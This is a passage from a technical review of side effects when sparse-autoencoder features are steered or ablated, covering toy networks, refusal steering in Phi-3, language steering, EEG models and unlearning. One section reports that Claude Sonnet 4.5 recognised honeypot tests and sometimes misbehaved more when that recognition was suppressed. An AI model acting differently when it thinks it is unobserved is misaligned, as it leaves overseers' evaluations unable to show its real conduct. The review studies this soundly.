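| Feature 8 at 0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 1.5 |
| Feature 1 at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

If neither feature is present, the negative push looks perfectly specific, because it lowers the readout of feature 1 from 0 to −1 and the output can't go below zero. If feature 1 is present, the same push erases it. The two directions overlap as much as any two can, so the crosstalk is as large as possible, but a test on inputs without feature 1 would miss it.

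Specificity can be high even when the partner is present and damaged. In the last row, feature 8 gains 1 and feature 1 loses 0.8. Averaging that loss over 31 outputs gives a specificity of about 39, slightly better than the median for steering the good SAE in the rerun. If inputs were sampled as in training, feature 1 would be present 5 percent of the time with an average value of 0.5, and erasing it each time would give a specificity of about 1,240. Bal's figure of 310 is therefore compatible with a push that erases the partner whenever it occurs.

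An inert match also doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the feature. Some of the other 127 latents may fire for feature 8, but Bal's matching rule uses only the latent with the closest decoder direction. Unlike latent ablation, directional ablation would set $a$ to zero here, removing whichever of the two features was present.

### Changing the number of dimensions

Bal audited SAEs at only one width, so the results can't show whether side effects shrink when a network has more room for its features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues varied how crowded the features were in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), but they attacked the input instead of steering. Their paper is the newer version of the study in which all 1,000 attacks on full-width networks failed.

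Their toy network receives evidence for $k$ classes, compresses it into $m$ dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. To change the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, an attack should move the activations along $w_t - w_s$. This also changes the score of any third class $l$ in proportion to $w_l \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, the same side effect that steering in that direction would have. An automatic search found input changes that had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the geometry. With two dimensions, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7 percent for two classes to 11.1 percent for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0 percent for five classes to 33.5 percent for twenty.

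Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This is good evidence that overlap determines which features an attack uses, because the rest of the network remained crowded. But an attacker searches for the input change that best exploits overlap, while someone steering a feature usually chooses the direction for other reasons. Attacks can therefore show that overlap can cause damage, but they are a poor guide to how much damage ordinary steering does.

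The same experimenters inserted narrow layers into image classifiers. They predicted from the output weights alone how an attack would affect the classes it did not target. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. However, separately trained classifiers developed very similar overlaps between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on that dataset, and visually similar classes such as cats and dogs lay close together. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from the data, and the side effects it causes would not be crosstalk between unrelated features.

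Other toy studies instead change sparsity to control the amount of superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the same kind of network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Widening a network can change which features overlap as well as how much. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports toy networks with 100 possible features. One with 5 dimensions represented 17 of them, with an average absolute overlap of 0.345, and one with 20 dimensions represented 41, with an average of 0.052. The two also differed in sparsity, so width may not explain the whole drop. Any 41 directions in 20 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.16, so the average can be as low as 0.052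 only if most pairs barely overlap and a few overlap strongly. Steering one feature in the wider network would therefore barely affect most others but could strongly affect one that overlaps heavily with it.

In the 12-feature networks of Prieto and colleagues, the feature directions were arranged in a circle at very small widths, in opposite pairs at 6 to 10 dimensions, and perpendicular to one another at 12. In their networks trained on Wikipedia text, the directions for the names of the months were nearly perpendicular at a width where those for Roman numerals still overlapped. So side effects may disappear at different widths for different features.

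No published toy study appears to steer a feature at several network widths and measure what happens to the other features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines how many features a toy network represents, which depends partly on its width. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* is similar in another respect, because it builds artificial activations from directions whose largest overlap the experimenter controls. But it measures how well a difference-of-means direction recovers the true one. A simple measure of how cleanly the examples separated from the counterexamples had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that recovery and −0.01 with the largest overlap. The missing experiment would take little compute, since Bal's whole audit runs in about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

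### Overlap that helps the network

Overlap between related words can help a network, as it did with "December" and "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues found that their networks reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames almost entirely from context. The network could barely recover these words when they were presented alone, but it explained more than half of their variance when the words that usually accompany them were present. In 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative offset usually kept "Beatles" out of the reconstructions of similar passages that didn't mention it.

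Prieto and colleagues didn't ablate word features in these text networks, but their result implies that removing the features of a few companion words would weaken the response to "Beatles" even if its own feature were left intact. This side effect would depend on overlap between features, but it wouldn't be crosstalk. The result also shows a limit of testing features one at a time, as Bal did for ablation, because such a test would find almost no response to "Beatles" in a network that usually handles the word well.

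Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) distinguish useful overlap from harmful overlap in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal Anthropic note whose claims they ask readers to treat with low confidence. In a network that rebuilds its input, the matrix $W^{\top}W$ lists how strongly each feature affects each output. They set one entry at a time to zero and measured the change in the network's error. If the error rose by more than a small threshold, they counted the entry as a real weight. The others are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions. By this criterion, a connection through which "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" would be a real weight, however it arose.

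Retraining the first toy network, which had 100 features in 20 dimensions, from a different random start reproduced the real weights but not the interference weights. In a second network, which had to compute combinations of 128 features in 16 dimensions, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. Therefore, neither the size of a leak nor cosine similarity alone is enough to determine whether the leak is part of what the network learned or noise.

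### From toy networks to language models

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) extends the test to a transformer with one layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It writes out all the connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, about 331 million from a model with 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the model's predictions worse whenever it has an effect, but other paths usually outweigh it. Its effect on the output was about a thousandth as large as that of the connections from "IN" with the strongest effects. Removing the least effective 70 percent of all connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats.

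A trained language model contains harmful leaks, but in normal use most connections barely influence its output. Steering might make the leaks matter more, because strongly amplifying the source feature would multiply their unwanted effect without necessarily strengthening the paths that counteract it. The experiment didn't test this, since it removed connections and didn't amplify features.

As Bal notes, the percentages should not carry over to language models. The toy network has a single output stage that reads each feature along the direction it was written in, whereas a language model has many later layers that may read features differently. The toy network's eight dimensions also led it to store features in opposite pairs, where one push can erase a whole feature. If overlaps in a large model are closer to those of random directions, the same push would instead shift many features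 slightly. But SAE latents in language models usually can't go below zero either, so the mismatch between ablation and steering could still occur wherever two features share an axis.

Bal tried the audit on GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, using an SAE published by other researchers. For each of 83 concepts, from astronomy to beekeeping, Bal wrote eight prompts about the concept and eight without it, and took the difference of means as the concept's direction. Only 7 concepts matched a latent, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5. One of the 7 latents was inert, but with so few cases, the true share of inert latents could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 58 percent. The median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so these interventions changed the concept's own words only about twice as much as words associated with the other concepts. These figures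 aren't comparable with the toy figures because specificity here depends on the output words chosen to represent each concept.

A few latents were each the closest match for many unrelated concepts. One was closest to 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive and negative similarities of magnitude 0.30 to 0.70. The same latents recurred in three sets of concepts. Bal suggests that the SAE's dictionary has too few separate directions for these concepts, but adds that the cause can't be determined from similarity alone. Chance overlap is unlikely, since two random directions in GPT-2-small's 768 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.036. It is plausible that the concept directions are impure, because with only eight prompts per side, the two sides could easily differ consistently in wording as well as in concept. Bal also found more concepts sharing a closest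 latent in a trial that used the same sentence templates for many countries.

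## Side effects reported when sparse-autoencoder features are steered

To study side effects in a full-size language model, researchers steer a latent, compare the model's behaviour before and after, and use controls to narrow down the causes of any side effect. They cannot steer a known feature and measure the effect on all the others, as Bal did in the toy network. Most of their studies establish that something besides the target changed, but few test whether it was unrelated in meaning to the target or whether its direction overlaps with the steered direction.

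### Biases that a latent was not named for

Five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 latents from the largest SAE, most related to social bias, politics or neutrality, and steered each by factors from −20 to 20. They tested general ability with two sets of exam questions, MMLU (57 subjects from mathematics to law) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. In one example at a factor of 12, the model ignored a request to complete a sentence about a nurse and talked about men who become schoolteachers.

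The safe steering range was about the same for all 29 latents, including one for Asian food and one for American history, so the damage outside that range probably has little to do with what a latent means. Steering too strongly for the later layers to handle would explain this. Weak interference with thousands of features at once would also explain it, because if features are spread evenly, every direction has about the same total overlap with them.

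Side effects also occurred within the safe range of steering strengths. Anthropic used the BBQ question set to measure nine kinds of social bias. Raising the steering strength of a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. On multiple-choice questions about politics, steering a latent for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. Steering a latent for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points.

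These results are surprising only if the labels describe how the latents affect the output. An automated method wrote the labels from texts that activate each latent, and Anthropic points out that a latent's effect on the output need not match those texts. A latent that responds to discussions of gender bias could make the model more biased, less biased or neither. A convincing label is also weak evidence that a latent matches a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training, yet scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

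The gender latent may not have a special connection with age. It also raised the overall BBQ score, so the age score may have risen as part of a general shift towards stereotyped answers. The age score also seems easy to move, since a latent for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered it by 17 percent. And 29 latents and 11 kinds of bias give 319 combinations, of which about 16 would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance. Aggregate bias scores can also conceal side effects, according to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*. It reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models, which the aggregate scores didn't reveal.

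For abortion and immigration, there is a direct check on whether the model already connects the two. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, left the activations alone and gave the model an opinion in the prompt:

| Opinion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
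| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Cautious about immigration | 51.9% | 51.9% |

Changing only the stated view on abortion moved the immigration answers by 35 points, more than steering did. The link is uneven, because prompts with strong views for and against abortion differed by only 8 points on immigration. Still, the two opinions are evidently linked in the model, as they are in many people's politics. Overlap could also contribute, since a prompt activates features that may leak into others. But a typical overlap causes very little leakage at ordinary activation strengths, so a real relation between the opinions is the better explanation. Durmus tried such prompts only for abortion and immigration, so the effect of the gender latent on age bias remains unexplained.

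### Refusal and the loss of general ability

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that amplifying refusal of dangerous requests can badly damage a model's arithmetic, though the two have little obvious connection. They worked with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and an SAE of 24,576 latents on its sixth layer. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, and when it refused, they listed the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each latent in turn at 12 and measured refusals on 250 requests from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Latent 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts the most, so they tested it further at 10 and 12.

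The table gives the results in percent. The two refusal columns come from Wild Guard. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Change to Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| SAE reconstruction, no steering | – | – | 66.5 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
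| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Latent 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Latent 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Both latents at 12 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

Steering also made the model more robust to attackers who build up to a harmful request over several turns. The attackers' average success rate fell from 55.9 percent to 42.7 percent when the latent was set to 10, and to 32.6 percent when it was set to 12.

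The refusals of safe prompts and the lost accuracy are different kinds of side effect. Goyal and Daumé make a similar distinction when they evaluate a model's unrelated abilities separately from behaviours related to the target. Overlap between directions isn't needed to explain the refusals of safe prompts. Safe and unsafe requests can look alike ("kill a Python process" is one of the test prompts), so a model that refuses more readily will refuse some of both. A plain safety instruction, without steering, also tripled the refusals of safe prompts.

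The same instruction left accuracy almost unchanged, so the loss of accuracy needs another explanation. O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the loss. They also rule out the SAE's reconstruction errors, because running the model on the reconstruction without steering made little difference. Steering a latent unrelated to safety, one for Western philosophy, made the model bring up philosophy in unrelated answers and lowered the benchmark scores too, sometimes by more than steering the refusal latent did.

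The size of the push doesn't fully explain the damage. This SAE scales its decoder directions to length one, so clamping either refusal latent at 12 moves the activations by nearly the same distance wherever the latents are normally inactive. Yet clamping latent 22373 lowered the GSM8K score by 47 points, while clamping latent 20528 lowered it by only 6. This difference also counts against the form of crosstalk in which a push leaks slightly into every feature, since two pushes of the same size should then do about equal harm. Crosstalk could still be responsible if latent 22373 happens to overlap strongly with a few features that matter for arithmetic, but O'Brien and colleagues did not look for such overlaps and describe their results as "entirely phenomenological".

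The search over 52 latents provides a further control, though only for the target effect. At the same clamp value, 39 of the 52 left refusals of unsafe prompts within 10 points of the unsteered rate, so clamping a latent to a high value does not by itself produce refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the two refusal latents and the philosophy latent, not for all 52, so their results do not show whether the loss of accuracy is equally specific. In the search, the philosophy latent raised refusals of safe prompts from 6 to 30 percent and lowered refusals of unsafe ones from 58 to 34 percent. The classifier that judged the answers may have counted some irrelevant philosophising as refusal.

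Attention steering suggests that such losses in accuracy can occur without steering along a feature direction. The method makes some attention heads, which move information between tokens, give more weight to a safety instruction. It raised refusals of unsafe prompts to about the same level as steering latent 22373 at 10 did, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores were within about two points of the latent's. One match in one model may be a coincidence, but it weakens the argument that lost accuracy is evidence of overlapping directions.

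Part of the loss on MMLU may reflect a bias towards answer C, which the steered model was much more likely to choose than any other, rather than a loss of knowledge. Always choosing C on questions with four options would score about 25 percent, close to the 26 percent that the model scored with both latents clamped. The bias would also explain why scores fell in all the main subject groups, including mathematics. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to which features steering has disturbed, because it can fall through one change in how the model picks an answer or through many small errors in what it represents.

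The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Clamping a refusal latent at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8 to 80.0 percent and lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9 to 60.7. The main text gives the refusal rate for safe prompts on a second test as 60.65 percent, but the appendix gives 8.00. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the GSM8K score. *AxBench* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for clamped latents in Google's Gemma models, whose outputs contained more of the intended concept but followed instructions less well.

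### Steering with a latent's natural strength

A push that stays close to the latent's normal activity avoids one of these complications. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, steered Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B towards German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. They ran 1,000 sentences through each model in six languages and looked for latents that were more active in one language than in the other five. They also used the average difference in activity to set the strength of the push, so they added roughly as much activity as a text in that language would have.

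They then asked the models to translate English sentences without naming the target language. Steering produced the intended language in 92 percent of cases on average, but the translations scored much worse on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. With Llama and French, for example, 99 percent of the outputs were in French, but their BLEU score was 22.6, compared with 44.0 when the prompt named the language instead. Across all models and languages, the BLEU score for steering was between 21 and 53 percent of the score for prompting.

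Zwirner and colleagues found that the steered models could still translate, and that their outputs were mostly correct translations followed by meaningless text. Steering towards German at every token continues after the translation is complete, and may make the model more likely to write more German than to stop. If so, the extra text comes from the intended effect of the steering. Increasing the steering strength by 50% improved the choice of language considerably and BLEU slightly, which is hard to reconcile with damage that grows in proportion to steering strength.

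A question-answering test with Llama separates the choice of language from the quality of the answer. The text and question were in English, and the answer was supposed to be in German, Spanish or Chinese. Among answers in the right language, the proportions that were correct were as follows:

| Language | Steering | Prompting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
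| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Steering alone scored slightly lower than prompting in all three languages, but the samples were small. Each language had 100 questions, and prompting alone got the model to answer in Chinese only 20 times, so its Chinese score of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.11. Any harm that steering at this strength does to the model's ability to answer questions is too small for this test to detect.

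The figures probably understate the side effects of steering a typical language latent, because Zwirner and colleagues tested the three best candidates in every layer (96 per language in Llama) and reported the one with the highest sum of language accuracy and BLEU. They compared steering latents with prompting and with steering individual neurons, but these comparisons do not show whether steering an unrelated latent at the same strength would also have made the models ramble.

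### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it on honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When the researchers suppressed these representations by steering, the model said much less often that it might be in a test, and it sometimes misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that in all these attempts its behaviour remained at least comparable to that of earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.1.

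Here the experimenters wanted to measure the change in behaviour, but its cause is uncertain for the same reasons as before. Recognising a test may itself make the model behave well. The system card gives an innocent explanation, that recognising the test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. The steered directions may also have contained more than the recognition of tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that the latents included one for "AI safety". Suppressing that latent might directly weaken the model's concern for safety, whether or not it noticed the test.

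The system card also reports that, in runs without steering, latent activity weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned, even among those in which the model never mentioned a test. The link therefore exists at normal strengths, as would be expected if the concepts were really related, though it accounts for only a small part of the variation. In its later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's awareness of tests is more pronounced but has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

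### Age and illness in models of brain recordings

*Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) measures a target and a possible side effect on the same scale and subtracts the effect of random interventions. It examines three models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp record. The models, SleepFM, LaBraM and REVE, have 128, 200 and 512 dimensions respectively. The data came from 3,036 patients, including children and adults, and doctors had found about 30 percent of the recordings abnormal.

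For a concept such as age, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues ranked the SAE's latents by how closely their decoder directions align with the direction that best separates the age groups. They clamped a growing fraction $f$ of the latents, beginning with the best aligned, at their average values in a target group. Two linear classifiers, or probes, then read the edited activations, one for the target concept and one for an off-target concept. The researchers trained the probes before the intervention and kept them fixed. They scored each probe by the probability $A$ that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. The selectivity of an intervention is the area between the two curves:

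$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(A_{\text{off}}(f) - A_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df$$

Once every latent is clamped, all recordings have the same activations and neither probe can distinguish them. The area therefore depends on which concept disappears first. Because one probe might be more fragile than the other, the researchers also clamped the latents in random order and subtracted the resulting average area. An excess near zero means choosing latents by their alignment was no more selective than choosing them at random.

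Some concepts could be changed by themselves, but others could not, even though they were clearly present in the activations. The most important case was age and pathology, where suppressing one always corrupted the other. Some interventions collapsed the whole representation, which Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call the "wrecking-ball" regime.

Because the probes read the activations immediately after the edit, the design excludes two causes that the language studies leave open: a later mechanism that connects the two concepts, and a later layer that fails on unfamiliar input. The off-target probe's score can change only if its direction overlaps with the decoder directions of the clamped latents. The estimated directions for age and pathology therefore do overlap, but this may have nothing to do with a shortage of dimensions. Slow waves in a waking adult's EEG can be a sign of illness, while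 in a young child they are normal, so representing age and pathology together would help a model be accurate. If abnormal recordings are also more common at some ages than at others, a probe for one concept will learn part of the other. The researchers had also fine-tuned all three models to separate normal from abnormal recordings, which favours emphasising any information that helps identify abnormality, including age.

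The off-target concept was age when the target was abnormality, and abnormality for every other target. These choices make sense for doctors, who want to know whether a model confuses the two concepts, but a test for crosstalk would need an off-target concept with no medical connection to the target. Comparing the three models would not isolate the effect of width, because they also differ in architecture and training.

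The random baseline clamps the same number of latents, but the best-aligned latents may be more active than random ones, so clamping them may change the activations more. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) addresses the same problem in experiments that edit the EEG signal itself. Filtering out the alpha rhythm, a prominent brain wave, changes a recording much more than filtering out a control band at a higher frequency, because EEG power falls as frequency rises. The experimenters therefore mixed the filtered signals with the original until both edits were the same size.

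## Side effects reported when a direction or feature is removed

Removing a direction should disturb an unrelated feature in proportion to the square of their overlap. When the overlap is small, this is far less than the disturbance from steering. Most published results seem consistent with this. For example, researchers who removed a direction associated with refusal reported little change on most unrelated benchmarks. But removal often has little effect on the target feature either, so mild side effects are only weak evidence that features barely overlap.

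### Removing the direction for moral value

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, removed a direction for moral value from language models and measured how the models' judgements of grammar and price changed. They started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and made two sets of 68 sentences from them. The first set has four versions of each sentence with progressively more grammatical errors. The second adds an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, at four price levels. Morality varies independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second. Human ratings of morality and grammaticality had a correlation of only 0.05.

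Many models did not keep these judgements apart. The table gives correlations for the models' ratings of grammar and economic value.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Economic ratings and the model's moral ratings | Economic ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
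| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

When rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about paying for clean water. Moral content influenced the grammar ratings, but moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price.

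For each layer, Cho and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. Ordinary directional ablation did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

$$h' = h - 2(\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

This doubled ablation reverses the moral component without changing its size. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68, but made its other judgements more accurate. The correlation between economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best of many layers, a choice that probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Grammar ratings also moved closer to human ones. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave similar results.

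As controls, the models also rated the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of kinds of weather. Ablation caused no consistent change in these ratings, which is evidence against general damage. The controls were easy to pass, though, because a question about the size of a horse has little moral content. The moral component is therefore probably small, and reversing it changes the activations very little. A harder control would be to ask the models something unrelated about the same 68 sentences, such as how many people each one mentions.

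### Overlap or a shared idea of goodness

The improvement in the grammar ratings is hard to explain by overlap between one moral direction and one grammar direction. Let $m$ be a sentence's moral value, $g$ its grammatical quality and $c$ the overlap between the two directions. If later layers read grammar along its own direction, the readout is as follows:

| Ablation of the moral direction | Readout of grammar |
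|---|---|
| None | $g + c\,m$ |
| Ordinary | $(1 - c^2)\,g$ |
| Doubled | $(1 - 2c^2)\,g - c\,m$ |

Ordinary ablation would remove the moral interference completely. Doubled ablation would only flip its sign, making the grammar ratings of sentences about bad actions too high instead of too low. That would leave the ratings no more accurate than before, but in the experiment they improved.

A likely reason is that the estimated direction carries only part of the moral information. If the model had read moral value only along that direction, reversing it would have inverted the moral ratings, giving a correlation near −0.92 instead of 0.68. The intervention covered every token at the layer, so the surviving information must lie along other directions in the same activations. Suppose moral value influences the grammar ratings by $b_1$ through the ablated direction and $b_2$ through the others.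 Ordinary ablation leaves $b_2$, while doubled ablation leaves $b_2 - b_1$, so the two parts partly cancel. This would explain why the grammar ratings improved and why ordinary ablation did too little.

If the other directions overlapped with grammar by chance, some would raise the grammar ratings of good actions and others would lower them. If the model instead applied one broad idea of goodness to deeds, sentences and purchases, all the directions would shift the ratings the same way. Cho and colleagues suggest that models learn shared representations of this kind because training text uses the word "good" for so many things. The entanglement was already present in models without instruction tuning, so later training isn't needed to produce it.

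The size of the effect is also evidence against chance overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings, moral value has about 0.6 times the weight of grammar (0.45 divided by 0.72). An overlap of 0.02, typical of unrelated directions in a model of this size, could produce that ratio only if the moral feature were about thirty times as active as the grammar feature.

Cho and colleagues doubt that superposition is the cause, because entanglement didn't fall as models grew. Across models, entanglement's correlation with residual stream width was −0.05 for grammar and −0.10 for price. This evidence against superposition is weaker than it looks, because random overlaps shrink only slowly with width and the models also differ in their training data and methods. Cho and colleagues also ruled out that the models simply rate unusual text lower. When the sentences were equally predictable at every level of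 grammar, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.40.

A shared concept is therefore the better explanation, though the experiment doesn't test it directly. One test would be to remove a direction for pleasantness, estimated from examples with no moral content, such as good and bad meals. If that also improved the grammar ratings, the cause would be something broader than morality.

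### Removing several latents at once

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) removed latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* to make a classifier rely on the right information. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that influence a decision and ablates those irrelevant to the task. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that guesses a person's profession partly from their gender. The latents to remove would include detectors of feminine pronouns.

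In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, removing 55 gender-related latents raised a classifier's worst-group accuracy from 24.4 to 76.0 percent. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of profession and gender the classifier handles worst. Removing 55 random latents left it at 24.4 percent. The information about profession largely survived the removal of the gender-related latents, since the error rate was only 24 percent even in the worst group. Some of those errors may come from leftover information about gender. If the 55 directions had overlapped strongly with the features for professions, removing them should have done more damage.

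The random latents show that removing just any 55 latents doesn't help, but they are weaker evidence about side effects. As with the random baseline for the EEG models, they may have been less active than the chosen latents, so removing them may have changed the activations less.

Researchers have also used latents to try to make a model lose specific knowledge, which is called unlearning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Gemma models, with questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Setting the biology latents to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to give them negative values. Doing this to individual latents made the models fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Changing several latents at once removed more topics, but the side effects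 were similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, an established method that retrains the model's weights.

Setting a latent to a negative value instead of zero is a form of steering, but it acts only where the latent is active. Replacing a latent's activity $z_i$ with $-k z_i$ changes the activations by $-(1+k)\,z_i d_i$. At $k = 20$, this change and the leak it causes into any overlapping feature are 21 times as large as under ablation. The leaks from several latents also combine. With ten latents active at 1 and random overlaps of 0.021, the typical total leak is about 0.07 for ablation and 1.4 at $k = 20$, which is more than a feature's typical value of 1. The results of Farrell and colleagues are consistent with this calculation, but they could also occur because the latents respond to more than dangerous biology or because the activations were pushed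 too far outside their normal range. The comparison with retraining doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Later methods are designed to edit more selectively. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) makes clamping conditional, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs. If such methods reduce damage by acting on fewer texts, the reduction would show how much harm came from unnecessary edits. Overlap would still cause side effects on other features wherever the edit applies.

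### Comparison with random directions

The usual control for directional ablation, removing random directions, comes from research on concept erasure, which removes a property from a model's activations to test whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe low among kinds of evidence about a feature because it shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses the information, Elazar and colleagues erased linguistic properties, such as part of speech, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Their erasure method, INLP, trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the classifier's direction, and repeats the process. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much harm, the loss might come from having fewer dimensions rather than from losing the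 property.

Random directions are a weak baseline when only a few directions are removed. On average, a random direction accounts for $1/m$ of the activations' squared length, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, or 0.13 percent with 768 dimensions. A direction that separates two groups of texts usually accounts for more, so removing it changes the activations more, whether or not it overlaps with other features.

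Removing random directions sometimes does more harm than removing the targeted ones. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports this for INLP in two of three cases. It did not happen with mean projection, which removes the difference-of-means direction, or with LEACE, which looks for the smallest change that hides the property from any linear classifier. In a second control, more useful for measuring side effects, the experimenters erased a property and then gave the model its correct values explicitly. Any remaining loss in performance cannot come from the missing property alone, so it is a sign of collateral damage. Performance recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP in all three cases. The choice of removal method can therefore change the side effects even when the target is the same.

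A single random direction is also an unreliable baseline. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy varied so much that as few as three directions could match the full model or fall far below it, so an unusually good random set could make an important property look irrelevant. Random directions can also affect steering results. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), pushing along one random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The main result still holds, because the chosen direction differed from the random one by 18 to 34 points.

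In another common control, researchers assign arbitrary labels to words and train a classifier to predict them, which it can do only by recognising each word. The appendix to *Amnesic Probing* points out that erasing these labels also erases the model's ability to tell words apart, which it needs to predict text. Harm from this control therefore doesn't show that removing an unrelated property is generally harmful.

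### When removing a latent changes nothing

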